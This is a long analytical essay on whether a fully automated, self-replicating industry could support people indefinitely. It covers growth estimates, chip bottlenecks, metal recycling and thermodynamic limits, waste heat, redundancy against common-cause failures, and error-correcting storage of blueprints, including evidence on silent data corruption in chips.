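Binder assumes that AI can do all the work of producing goods at a reasonable cost, and otherwise leaves technology unchanged. Binder's tables also rely on the assumption that a robot industry would repair itself reliably. The result therefore can't be used to judge whether or when such AI will exist, or whether the repairs would be reliable. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says little about how likely it is. That seems right, although showing that it is possible is already useful. Many forecasts of slow growth rest on doubts about automation, and Binder has shown that factories, ore and building times would not by themselves keep growth slow.

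Trammell and Korinek (2023) reach a similar conclusion from growth theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They find that if machines can fully replace workers in production, growth speeds up dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. But in a 2025 revision they report little sign of this in the data so far, even in the supply chains for robots and computers.

They also show why a constant rate can't last. In one of their models, output requires both machines and a fixed amount of land. If landowners receive 5% of income, long-run growth is twenty times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1% a year would give growth of 20% a year. Without technological progress, growth eventually stops. Binder's tables don't include this limit on land, so his rates are best read as applying to the first few doublings.

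### Would chips hold everything up?

Some of Binder's readers think advanced chips would be the real bottleneck. Chip factories take years to build, and all their suppliers would have to expand at the same time. Spending ten times as much might not get the factories built any sooner.

Binder replies that the economy could start building chip factories early because chips are only a small part of what it would need. If the economy grows at 0.8 a year and a chip factory takes two years to build, planners must build for about five times today's demand. Building that far ahead is wasteful, but data centres make up only half a per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy. Existing trends also support his argument. According to Trammell and Korinek, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI matched the brain's efficiency, and that capacity had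 been doubling about every ten months.

This doesn't settle the matter, because chipmakers have expanded capacity this fast partly through better designs and partly by drawing engineers and materials from a much larger economy. If the whole economy doubles each year, they have no larger economy to draw on. The tables also group specialised suppliers, such as makers of lithography machines, in the same industries as much simpler firms. Binder accepts that this could hide a bottleneck and has not studied the chip supply chain in detail. Such a bottleneck would matter most during growth, because a stationary economy only has to replace the chips that fail.

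### The last few tasks

Many economists expect slow growth because they doubt that machines will take over every task soon. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain with weak links and argues that growth can't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of those links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti) estimates that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given them new tasks, they would have missed out on 87% of their productivity growth by 2023.

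Jones and Tonetti forecast that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30%.

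Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that production could still grow greatly even if machines couldn't do a few tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, all the workers machines replaced could move to those tasks, and production could rise twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a more general formula. Suppose machines can do all but a fraction f of tasks in unlimited amounts, and people share out the rest. Output then rises by a factor of

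f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that gets further below zero the harder it is for one task to make up for another. If f is 0.1 and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. If f is 0.25 and ρ is −2, it rises eightfold. In the extreme case, where no task can make up for another at all, the formula becomes 1/f, which is Binder's twentyfold.

Binder uses the most pessimistic version of the formula and still gets a large answer. But he assumes that displaced office workers and drivers can do any remaining task, wherever it is. If the remaining tasks are repairing power lines in remote places and adjusting chip-making equipment, many of these workers can't do them.

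### The first few years

No country has the right mix of industries for this kind of growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today, but 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. The share of primary metals, such as steel and aluminium, rises from 0.6% to 6.7%. The machinery industry can't equip all the others until it has expanded. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after full automation becomes possible, and about two more years to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for machine tools and building workers.

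In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, much as in Cotra's weaker milestone. They think this could raise output about tenfold by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by doubling the manual workforce as office workers move into manual jobs. This estimate is probably too high, because firms differ in productivity partly due to location, prices and measurement errors. Binder assumes that AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between plants.

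In Davidson and Hadshar's second stage, robots take over the work and can double their numbers in about a year. One of their methods compares American manufacturers' annual output with the value of their equipment, which gives a doubling time of about two years. They shorten this because they expect AI to manage the factories better. The result agrees with Binder's, but it isn't independent confirmation, since Forethought credits Binder with helping to suggest the method. The third stage relies on microscopic machines that copy themselves in days or weeks. Most of the evidence for it is biological. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

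### Who would buy it all?

A von Neumann economy could keep growing after people have what they want, because most of its output goes into building more factories. This answers another objection, that growth should stop because nobody wants a new car every other day. Competition might lead factory owners to keep expanding. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

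For a system meant to support people, however, the objection is a good guide to how big it should be. Once it can provide for everyone and cope with breakdowns, further growth uses up ore and energy for little benefit.

### What people could get

According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half of its output would still double every 20 months, as would the goods and services going to people. Binder seems to mean half of what remains after replacing worn-out equipment, which in the one-good example gives a growth rate of 0.4 per year and a doubling time of 21 months. If half of total output had to cover replacements as well as growth, doubling would take about two years.

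None of these researchers has worked out how much it would take to give everyone adequate food, housing, energy and care. Binder considers only a much more generous standard, in which everyone lives like a wealthy American. This would take more than ten times today's physical output, and he thinks it would be possible within about a decade of full automation. If growth starts at 0.79 a year and people take half of what is left after replacements, a tenfold increase takes about six years, or about ten if the economy runs on solar power. Neither figure includes the slow early years.

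A more modest standard is providing the basics for everyone. Suppose this takes as much as the whole world produces now, which is probably an overestimate, since much of today's output goes to other things. In the one-good example, an economy that isn't growing would have to be about an eighth larger than today's to cover replacements. If it were twice today's size, half of its output would provide the basics for everyone, and it could still double every two years. At ten times today's size, the basics would take a tenth of its output.

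These shares are rough because the fastest-growing economy makes steel, machine tools and factory buildings, but almost no food, homes or medicine. An economy for people would need farms, waterworks and clinics, some of which work very differently from a machine factory.

Housing, for example, needs far more capital. If a house costs twenty times its yearly rent and lasts fifty years, supplying one unit of housing a year takes 20 units of capital, compared with 1.25 for one unit of goods in a stationary one-good economy. Housing is therefore slow to build up, but replacing worn-out houses takes only 0.4 units a year. Food production is also limited, because wheat takes months to grow however many robots tend it. But people can eat only so much, so food production doesn't need to double every year.

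Care is the hardest to price because no robot can yet do this work, and many people may want a human to do it anyway. If one person in fifty needed a robot's help day and night, that would take about 160 million robots, costing roughly $5 trillion at Binder's price of $30,000 each. Replacing them every five years would cost about $1 trillion a year, or less than 1% of what the world produces today.

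Growth in the number of machines raises consumption less when production still needs people. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where machines reproduce without human help, but consumer goods still take a fixed mixture of machine and human work. If each accounts for half, consumption grows half as fast as the number of machines. If the number of machines grew at a rate of 0.4 a year, it would double in 21 months, while consumption would take three and a half years to double.

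A fast-growing economy should also use different equipment from a stationary one. Fast growth favours machines that take few resources to build but soon wear out, because a machine's later output matters little once there are many more machines. Suppose each unit of such equipment yields 1.2 units a year and loses 0.3 to wear. It can then grow at 0.9 a year, compared with 0.8 for longer-lasting equipment. But in a stationary economy, replacing it takes a quarter of all output instead of a ninth. For every unit that people receive, the economy must make nearly three times as much replacement equipment, using the ore and energy this requires.

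## Could it support people indefinitely?

"Indefinitely" could mean for centuries, for as long as the Earth is habitable, or forever. Machines that can do all the work could probably support people for centuries if they recycle the phosphorus that crops need and can restart after a worldwide failure. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, until the brightening Sun makes it too hot for oceans. No law of physics prevents an industry from lasting that long, but it would have to stop growing and recover from every disaster. Supporting people forever appears impossible, because usable energy will eventually run out.

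### Can an industry recycle everything?

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought that industrial society would run out of materials long before the Sun failed. In *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) he pointed out that the Earth receives a steady flow of energy from the Sun but almost no new matter. He later proposed a "fourth law" of thermodynamics, under which complete recycling of matter is impossible. When a tyre wears down, for example, its rubber and zinc end up as dust along thousands of kilometres of road, and nobody can gather all of it.

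The established laws of thermodynamics don't imply this. They allow anyone with an outside source of energy to separate a mixture, and they set a minimum for the work it takes. For one mole of a substance, the minimum is about

W = RT ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and x is the substance's share of the mixture. As *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026) points out, purifying a material takes more work the more diluted it is. But the logarithm makes the minimum rise slowly. Ordinary rock contains about 20 parts per million of lead, and separating a tonne of lead from it would take at least 0.2 gigajoules, not counting the energy to break chemical bonds. Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, puts the real cost at about 400,000 gigajoules. The difference arises mostly because someone has to dig up and process 50,000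 tonnes of rock.

Robert Ayres, a physicist who worked on environmental economics, had already answered the fourth law in *The second law, the fourth law, recycling and limits to growth* (1999). He argued that total recycling is possible with an outside source of energy and a large stockpile of inactive material. Suppose an industry throws away a million tonnes of metal a year, and its recycling plants can recover 2% of whatever is in the dump each year. The dump will grow until it holds 50 million tonnes. The plants will then recover a million tonnes a year, as much as the industry throws away. Any metal they miss stays in the dump and can be recovered later.

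This works only for metal that stays in the dump, because any metal lost as dust or rust shrinks the stock. Suppose a metal goes into products that last 20 years, and a fixed share of it remains after each round of use and recycling.

| Recovered per cycle | Left after 200 years | Left after 2,000 years | Left after 20,000 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | none | 130 years |
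| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 1,400 years |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 14,000 years |

An industry could lose no more than about one part in 70 million of its metal per cycle if half were to remain after a billion years. Losses that low are hardly realistic, so a very long-lived industry would have to keep mining.

How much a self-replicating industry must mine depends on how well it recycles. An industry that kept 100 million tonnes of lead in use after running out of lead ore would, at 90% recovery, have to extract 500,000 tonnes a year from ordinary rock. At Ayres's figure, this would take about 30% of the energy the world uses now. At 99% recovery it would take 3%, and at 99.9% it would take 0.3%. Georgescu-Roegen was right that some matter is always lost, but an industry can replace it if the losses are small and energy is plentiful. The same calculation applies to every scarce metal,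 which is another reason to use few of them.

### How well people recycle now

Today's industry is far from 99%. *Losses and lifetimes of metals in the economy* (Charpentier Poncelet, Helbig et al., 2022) modelled what would happen to 61 newly mined metals if current practices continued. Iron and the metals used with it in steel would stay in use for an average of 150 years, and metals such as copper and aluminium for 50. Specialty metals, including many used in electronics and batteries, would last an average of only 12 years. After 500 years, about 5% of the iron would still be in use.

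Materials for chips are lost especially quickly. Gallium lasts less than a year on average, because producers discard nearly all of it while extracting other metals. Even when people try to recycle a metal, collection and sorting seldom recover 90% of it. Recycling also mixes metals, so copper from old wiring, for instance, contaminates new steel. According to *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025), a single steel alloy may contain up to 20 elements, and the European Union recycles only 24% of its metals.

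These figures reflect cheap ore and products not designed for disassembly, so they are weak evidence of what is possible. A self-replicating industry would have an advantage in recycling because it would have blueprints specifying the exact alloy in each part of every machine it scrapped.

Phosphorus may be a more urgent problem than any metal. Every living thing needs it, and Ayres stresses that it has no substitute. It comes mainly from one mineral, apatite, and Ayres thought in 2005 that there was enough ore for a couple of hundred years. Once farmers spread it on fields, much of it binds to the soil in forms that plants can't use. Unlike lead, phosphorus is common in ordinary rock, so running out of ore need not end farming. But over several centuries the machines would have to recover it from sewage and soil, or extract it from poorer rock.

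### Energy and waste heat

Sunlight will last as long as the Earth is habitable, and Ayres calculates that the world economy runs on little more than 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the surface. Georgescu-Roegen doubted that solar power could sustain itself, because collectors must supply enough energy to build their own replacements and still leave some for other uses. Ayres replied that this judgement rested on an early prototype, but he thought nobody could estimate the efficiency of a whole industry that reproduced itself on solar power.

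Binder's calculation gives a partial answer. If an economy running on solar panels can double every 18 months, its panels must supply much more energy than it takes to replace them. An economy that wasn't growing could use the surplus to make extra batteries for nights and cloudy weeks.

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming with the formula

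ΔT/T = (1 + 4Q / (S(1 − A)))^(1/4) − 1

where T is the Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvins, Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Waste heat now comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the Earth by about 0.01°C. That is tiny compared with the effect of greenhouse gases.

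At ten times today's energy use, waste heat would warm the Earth by 0.1°C. At a hundred times, it would add 1.2°C, and at 500 times about 6°C, which Balbi and Lingam take as enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. If energy use grew by 1% a year, it would reach 500 times today's level in about 620 years. If it doubled every 11 months, as machines do in Binder's central case, it would get there in only eight years. Shortages of other things would presumably stop such growth first.

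Solar power adds less heat than nuclear or fossil power, since most of the light would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam find that ideal solar panels would add at most 30% as much heat for the same energy. Real panels convert only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so they would reduce the heat by less. Even ideal panels would allow only about 120 more years of 1% annual growth in energy use.

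So waste heat limits how large the system can grow, but not how long it can last. An industry using ten times today's energy could run for a million years without its waste heat warming the Earth by more than that first 0.1°C.

To support people after Earth becomes uninhabitable, the system would have to take them into space. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that an institution run by advanced AI could leave Earth before the Sun's expansion ends life there, and might survive for trillions of years. The institution would still eventually use up the energy within its reach, because the second law of thermodynamics allows recycling but not using the same energy forever.

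### Spare machines and shared failures

Machines will break down, so the system needs spare capacity. Suppose a city needs ten pumps, and each pump is out of service 5% of the time. If the city has exactly ten, all of them will be working only 60% of the time. With twelve pumps, at least ten will be working 98% of the time, and with fourteen, 99.96% of the time.

Those figures assume that pumps fail independently. Common-cause failures, in which one event or flaw disables many machines at once, are much harder to guard against. Suppose a region needs one working water plant, each plant is down 1% of the time because of its own breakdowns, and a solar storm shuts down every plant for five weeks once a century.

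| Plants | Average time without water per year, own breakdowns only | With the solar storm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 96 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 9.3 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 8.4 hours |
| 10 | practically none | 8.4 hours |

A second plant helps a great deal, but plants beyond the third make almost no difference. The average also understates how bad the storm would be, because people would go without water for five weeks in a row.

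Solar storms disturb the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines and can damage transformers. In March 1989 a storm brought down Quebec's grid within two minutes and left six million people without power for about nine hours. A stronger storm could affect many countries, and large transformers can take more than a year to replace. Keeping spare transformers, switching off vulnerable lines when a storm is on its way, and giving water plants their own local power would help much more than adding power stations to the same grid.

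An industry can build all its own machines more easily if they use the same few parts, but this also makes common-cause failures worse. If every pump, drill and robot has the same motor, a flaw in that motor could stop all of them. Software is even more uniform. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A machine industry would need several different designs for its most important equipment, even though it would then have to make more kinds of parts.

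Forethought argues that if an AI-run institution kept copies of everything it needed all over the world, only a global event could destroy it. The natural disasters that most threaten civilisation would fill the sky with dust and block the Sun for a few years, but Forethought thinks a well-prepared AI civilisation could easily survive on other sources of energy.

Keeping people alive would be harder than keeping the machines running, and would need its own plan, because crops need light. In one of the trials described below, three people had 23 square metres of indoor crops each. If the lamps used an average of 200 watts per square metre, growing that much for eight billion people would take about 37 terawatts, nearly twice the rate at which the world uses energy now. Storing several years' food would be much easier than growing it under lamps.

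### Starting again

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, operators had restored nearly all of it by the next morning. They began with hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power, and they also drew electricity from France and Morocco. After a worldwide shutdown, neighbouring countries would have no electricity to supply.

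Some equipment doesn't survive a long stop. In an aluminium smelter, the molten metal can solidify within hours of losing power. Factories also depend on one another, as the chip factory and its repair robots do, so each must have enough spare parts to last until its suppliers are running again. Food stores have to last even longer. If it takes four months to restore irrigation and fertiliser supplies, and another five to grow a crop, people will need at least nine months of stored food.

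The longer the system has to last, the more it matters that it can be restarted after a failure. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of failing beyond recovery. It would then have a 95% chance of surviving for 500 years, a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000, and practically no chance of surviving for a million. Nobody has measured this risk for a machine industry, since none exists. But the example shows that supporting people for as long as the Earth is habitable, perhaps a billion years, would require far greater safety than supporting them for centuries.

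### Lessons from sealed habitats

Machines might have to replace some of what nature does for people, as well as the work of humans. The best-known attempt was Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona where eight people lived for two years from 1991. They grew most of their food, but they were often hungry, and farming and maintenance took up much of their time. Over sixteen months, oxygen fell from about 21% of the air to 14.5%, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide, and the building's concrete absorbed much of that carbon dioxide before the plants could turn it back into oxygen.

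Smaller and simpler habitats have done better. In NASA tests between 1995 and 1997, a wheat crop renewed the air for one person for 15 days, according to *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization*. China has since run much longer trials at Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory in Beijing. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* describes one that lasted 105 days, with 69 square metres of crops. The plants could absorb all the carbon dioxide from one man and two women, but not from three men, so the system had very little margin.

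In a later trial, two crews of four took turns living in Lunar Palace 1 for a total of 370 days. *Microbiomes of air dust* reports that the habitat covered only 160 square metres and had more than 35 kinds of crop. *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics* reports that it provided air, water and food for a crew of four for a year.

Other trials described as closed were less so. In a 180-day trial with four people in Shenzhen, operators ventilated the cabins whenever oxygen fell below 19% or there was too little carbon dioxide for the plants, according to *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation*. The planned diet, described in *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement*, also included sea fish, which can't have come from the four greenhouses. Automatic controls ran the life support, but the crew tended the crops. These trials are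 good evidence that a few people can live on recycled air and water for months, but not that machines could do the farming and repairs.

The trials are also much harder than the task on Earth, because a sealed room has so little air. Four people breathe out enough carbon dioxide to raise its concentration in Lunar Palace 1 by more than 4,000 parts per million a day. In the Earth's atmosphere, even with all the world's industry running, it rises by two or three parts per million a year, which leaves decades to respond if something goes wrong.

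Machines on Earth can therefore rely on the existing biosphere for air, rainfall and most of the work of keeping soil fertile. Ayres thinks they will have to, arguing that people couldn't replace all of these services on a barren planet within 200 years and that farming with sunlight, topsoil and rain will remain essential for much longer. He knew of no industrial way to get oxygen from carbon dioxide, but a NASA instrument did so on Mars in 2021. His broader point still seems right, because managing a whole ecosystem involves much more than making oxygen. An infrastructure that damaged the biosphere while supplying people with goods could leave them worse off.

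### Could people take over again?

If the machines failed, people might no longer know how to do the work themselves. The best direct evidence on whether people lose skills that they hand to AI comes from medicine, and it is mixed. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skills this way, and identified a change in the patients or the season as possible explanations for the drop.

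*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors did better with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they stopped using it. With so few doctors, the trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill.

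Both studies looked at people who already had the skill and had used AI for a few years at most. If the infrastructure ran for centuries, most people would never have learned the work. If the youngest engineers were 25 when the machines took over and nobody trained as an engineer after that, the last of them would reach retirement age about 40 years later.

Written records would be of limited help, because they can omit details that nobody knew were important. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, few records of the process remained and almost all the experts had left, so production took years to resume. Engineers eventually found that the new process removed an impurity that the original makers had unknowingly relied on.

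Even skilled people might be unable to run a system built for robots. Much of its equipment would have no driver's cab, handles or walkways. The system might also be far too big for them. If machines had expanded production to ten times today's level, the whole human workforce could probably keep only a small part of it going.

A more realistic fallback would be a separate, simpler system for water, food, heat and basic medicine, which people could run and repair without new chips. They would have to practise using it. If running it required 5% of the population, and each of those people trained for one month a year, the training would take about 0.4% of the population's total time. People would also have to keep enough land, seed and hand-operated wells, even if the machines had not failed for generations.

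## How far can redundancy and error correction prevent copying errors?

A machine industry could make random errors in its blueprint so rare that it would probably never suffer one, even in a trillion replications. The mathematics has been settled for decades, and the extra storage is cheap. But the calculations hold only if faults affect each copy independently. Companies that run large data centres have found that some of their chips repeatedly make mistakes that go unnoticed, and such a chip can corrupt several copies in the same way.

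### Majority voting

The simplest protection is to keep several copies of the blueprint and use the majority value for each bit. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong when a machine reads it. With three copies, the vote fails only if at least two are wrong at the same bit. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3 × (10^−6)², or 3 in 10^12. With five copies, at least three must be wrong. There are ten ways to choose three from five, so the chance is about 10 × (10^−6)³, or 1 in 10^17.

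These numbers are tiny, but a self-replicating industry would copy many bits. For example, copying a blueprint of 10^12 bits (125 gigabytes) in each of 10^12 replications would mean copying 10^24 bits.

| Copies | Chance that a bit is wrong after the vote | Wrong bits per new blueprint | Wrong bits in 10^12 replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10^6 | 1 million | 10^18 |
| 3 | 3 in 10^12 | 3 | 3 trillion |
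| 5 | 1 in 10^17 | 0.00001 | 10 million |
| 7 | 3.5 in 10^23 | practically none | 35 |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10^28 | practically none | 0.0001 |

Five copies would let ten million errors through, enough for natural selection to act on if even a few of them helped a machine spread. With nine copies, the chance of even one error in the whole trillion replications is only about 1 in 8,000. Nine copies take up 1.1 terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive, but they should be stored separately so that a single failure can't destroy them all.

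The machines have to compare their nine files and correct them by majority vote at every replication. If a lineage copied the files separately and never compared them, about 9% of the bits in each file would be wrong after 100,000 generations, and even a nine-way vote would then get about one bit in 1,800 wrong.

### Codes and checksums

Keeping nine full copies wastes storage, because nearly all the bits in them are right. Error-correcting codes need much less extra storage. One simple code arranges 16 bits in a four-by-four grid and adds one bit to each row and each column to make its number of 1s even. If a bit in the grid flips, one row and one column will have an odd number of 1s, and the wrong bit is where they cross. This takes 8 extra bits for 16. A thousand-by-thousand grid needs only 2,000 extra bits for a million, or 0.2%, but the code can still correct only one error per grid.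 The memory in most servers uses 8 extra bits for every 64, which is enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two.

A checksum can detect errors but not correct them. It is a short number calculated from a whole file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. With a good 256-bit checksum, the chance that a randomly damaged file still matches is about 1 in 10^77. Detection is often enough for a replicator with several copies of its blueprint, because it can discard a damaged copy and use another.

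In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much extra storage error correction needs in principle. His noisy channel theorem covers anything that takes in bits and gives them back with some errors, such as a cable, or a disk that someone reads years later. If each bit flips with probability p, independently of the others, the channel's capacity is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

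For long enough messages, there is a code that makes the chance of any error as small as you like while storing only slightly more than 1/C bits for each bit of the message, where C is the channel's capacity. If 10% of bits flip, this requires storing nearly twice as many bits. If 1% flip, it requires 9% more, and if one in a million flips, 0.002% more. Shannon proved that such codes exist without showing how to construct them, but today's best codes come close to his limit, as Forethought notes.

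### Computing with unreliable parts

Checking a blueprint takes computation, and computers make mistakes too. One remedy is to break a computation into steps, run each step several times on different hardware, and pass on the most common result. Each extra copy cuts the risk by a large factor, so the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A computation of w steps therefore takes on the order of w log w operations. Forethought credits this result to von Neumann's 1952 work and to Nicholas Pippenger's 1990 survey of later developments. If each step fails one time in a million, five copies are enough to run 10^12 steps with a 1 in 100,000 chance of any error. Nine copies, less than twice as many, are enough to run a trillion times as many steps (10^24) with a risk of about 1 in 8,000.

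The device that counts the votes can also fail. Von Neumann dealt with this by never relying on a single one. In his design each signal travels on a bundle of wires, and the bundle passes through a layer of voting devices, each of which takes three wires at random and outputs the majority. If a share x of the wires is wrong and each device errs with probability ε, the share that is wrong afterwards is

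x′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

Suppose the devices' error rate, ε, is 1% and a tenth of the wires are wrong. One layer of voting reduces that share to 3.7%, a second to 1.4% and a third to 1.1%. The share never falls below 1%, which is harmless as long as the next part of the machine reads the whole bundle. If the devices err more than one time in six, the signal is eventually lost however many wires there are.

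### A billion years of storage

In Forethought's study of lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use these results to argue that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Written constitutions and scriptures leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote them about a new situation. An AI system that had learned the goals in detail could answer such questions. Because the system is a file, an institution could store it with error correction, keep copies around the world so that only a global disaster or deliberate action could destroy them all, and start a fresh copy whenever it needed a ruling.

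One rough calculation estimates how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte (8 × 10^15 bits) intact for a billion years, using an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 in 10^11 per bit per day. Without protection, a bit would have only a 0.4% chance of never flipping in that time. With three copies and a daily vote that resets any bit in the minority, about two million bits would still be wrong at the end. With five copies, there is a 99.99% chance that every bit would be right.

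Larger accidents, such as fires and earthquakes, need separate protection. If each storage site has a 0.1% chance of being lost on any given day, and the institution replaces a lost site within a day, five sites have a 99.96% chance of getting through a billion years without all being lost at once. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes in all. Few institutions would want to store everything 25 times, but doing so for a blueprint, or for the handful of AI systems that make the important decisions, is a trivial expense.

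The hardware has to keep running throughout, with power and replacement parts. The calculation therefore shows that a working industry could preserve its records, but it is of little use for predicting whether data would survive on an unattended disk in storage.

### Chips that give wrong answers

Real storage does better than one wrong bit in a million, but it isn't perfect. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 study in which the physics laboratory CERN wrote 97 petabytes of data and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted. That is about one byte in 800 million, a rate that would leave about 150 wrong bytes in a 125-gigabyte blueprint. Processors also make errors. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported that Google had found processors that passed their factory tests but occasionally got a calculation wrong. Engineers call this silent data corruption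 because the hardware gives no warning. These errors took longer to come to light than storage errors, as engineers used to assume that a faulty processor would crash.

Only a small minority of chips are faulty. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of more than a million processors at the Chinese company Alibaba, of which 3.6 in every 10,000 corrupted data silently. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one chip in a thousand at Google is faulty, with little improvement over four generations of hardware. In its tests, a typical faulty processor gave a wrong output about once every seven weeks of checking. At that rate, a fleet of a million chips with a thousand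 faulty ones would produce about 20 wrong outputs a day.

Two studies from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, examine the graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI models. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training and traced 18 incidents to 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a job running on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. Every fault recurred on the GPU where it first appeared, sometimes within seconds and sometimes after days. The monitoring slowed training by less than 1%, which is far less overhead than running everything twice.

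Factory tests miss many of these chips. The manufacturer's own diagnostics found only two of the eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined, though the company had already removed the GPUs that failed earlier tests. Some chips also become faulty later. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs and found that 40% of the faults appeared about a year after installation. At Alibaba, by contrast, tests run before processors entered service caught 90% of the faulty ones the company has identified.

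The true rates are probably higher than reported, because a company can count only the faults its tests detect. Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs* (2026) describes a new checking method from Stanford and Google that found 39% more defective servers than the existing checks in the same test programs. Perhaps one chip in a thousand would therefore be unreliable in a self-replicating industry, which would have to keep testing chips throughout their working lives.

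### Copies that fail together

Extra copies of a blueprint don't protect against a common-cause failure, which corrupts all the copies at once. If one replication in a billion had such a failure, a trillion replications would produce about 1,000 bad blueprints, however many copies the machines kept.

Faulty chips can put the same error in several copies. Wang and colleagues found that a given defect tends to flip the same bits each time. If one defective chip wrote all nine copies of a blueprint, it could make the same mistake in each, and a vote among them would not detect it. Using different cores of one chip isn't enough, since in about half of the faulty processors every core had the defect. Heat can also bring out faults in many chips at once. One processor at Alibaba passed days of tests when cool but made errors above 59°C, well within its normal range, so a cooling failure in a blueprint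 archive might affect several copies in the same hour. The copies need separate chips in separate buildings, and preferably chips of different designs.

The checking equipment can also fail. Suppose a single chip compares the nine copies and writes out the result, which takes an hour. If one chip in a thousand is faulty, and a faulty one errs every seven weeks or so, about 800,000 of the trillion new machines would receive a bad blueprint, instead of practically none. A checksum won't catch the error if the same chip calculates it afterwards, because the checksum will match the corrupted file. Sometimes the check itself is at fault. Alibaba's engineers spent weeks investigating reports of damaged customer data before they found a processor that was miscalculating checksums. In one of ByteDance's GPUs, a bit flipped in memory and the built-in error correction didn't react. The remedy requires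 only a second chip, which can compare the finished blueprint with a checksum that the industry has stored since the original design.

The methods above apply to discrete data, where each bit is either 0 or 1 and a machine can restore a slightly weak signal to the nearest value. A machine can't correct a copy of a physical pattern this way, because a length can take any value. If a factory made each new measuring gauge by copying the last one, with a random error of 0.1% each time, the gauge would typically be off by about 1% after 100 generations and 10% after 10,000. The blueprint should therefore give lengths as numbers, and the machines should measure them against a fixed standard, such as the wavelength of a particular colour of light. This drift is less of a worry for AI systems, because nearly all of them already run on discrete numbers.

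Damaged copies also need prompt replacement. In the billion-year calculation, voting once a year would leave about 13 wrong bits in the petabyte, while voting daily would probably leave none. Slow rebuilding is much worse. If the institution took a month to replace a lost site, all five sites could be expected to fail together within a few million years, compared with nearly three trillion years if it took a day. A solar storm that stopped industry for several months would slow repairs when the archives were most likely to be lost.

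### How living things copy DNA

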